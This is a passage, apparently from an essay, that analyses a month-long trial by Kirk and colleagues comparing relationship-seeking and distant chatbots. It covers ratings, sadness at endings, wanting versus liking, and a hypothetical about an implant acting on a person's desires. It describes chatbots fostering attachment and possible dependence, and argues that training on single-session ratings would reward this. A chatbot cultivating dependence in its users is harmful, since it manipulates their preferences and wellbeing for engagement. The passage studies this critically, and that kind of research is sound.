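| What people reported | Average effect of relationship-seeking | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stayed about the same |
| How far it seemed to understand them | 10.3 points higher | Fell for all versions, but faster for relationship-seeking ones |
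| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose for all versions, but faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher at the end | Compared with answers at the start |

The first three rows contain ratings of the chatbot. The last row is the best evidence of a changed preference, since the researchers measured people's intention before and after and adjusted for each person's starting point. After a month, people who had used a relationship-seeking chatbot wanted AI companionship more than those who had used a distant one. The difference is modest and is based on what people said they would do.

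The evidence on behaviour is weaker. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 per cent did. But those with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so on average, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting had begun to separate from liking. They classified participants by whether each rose or fell, using sadness at the end of conversations as the sign of wanting. Both rose for 45 per cent of participants, while another 23 per cent wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. This second pattern was more common among people who used relationship-seeking chatbots, with about one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

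The separation between wanting and liking is less clear than this suggests. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad about an ending without craving what came before. Reported sadness also differs from the wanting in the animal experiments, which need not be conscious. And liking had not disappeared, since after twenty sessions people still found the relationship-seeking versions somewhat more engaging.

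The participants' greater interest in AI companionship would be an informed preference if they had simply learned that it was better than they had thought. Some of the results count against this explanation. The chatbot became less engaging and seemed less understanding over the month, and four weeks of relationship-seeking produced no measurable benefit to people's emotional health or social life. If people had only been learning what it was like, those discoveries should have reduced their interest. But they had also learned that such a chatbot could improve their mood for a while, which somebody might reasonably want. The trial can't determine how much of the new preference came from information and how much from attachment.

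An AI that trusted these users' ratings would predictably and wrongly favour the relationship-seeking versions. Developers typically train chatbots on preferences from single conversations, and these versions had their largest advantage in the first session. By the twentieth session, that advantage had shrunk by 62 per cent, but users still rated them higher. If the AI instead aimed to satisfy the growing demand for companionship, it would be responding to a demand that it had helped to create.

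A chatbot differs greatly from an implant because it affects people through what they read, and they can find it tiresome. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, while the most intense ones put people off. A current that acted directly on Marta's desires would not need to appeal to her, so increasing it might never put her off.

In a separate trial by the same researchers, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not detectably change how much people wanted AI companionship, although a month of daily conversations did. An AI that gave Marta one hour with the implant and found no craving a month later would therefore have little reason to assume that an hour every Sunday was safe.
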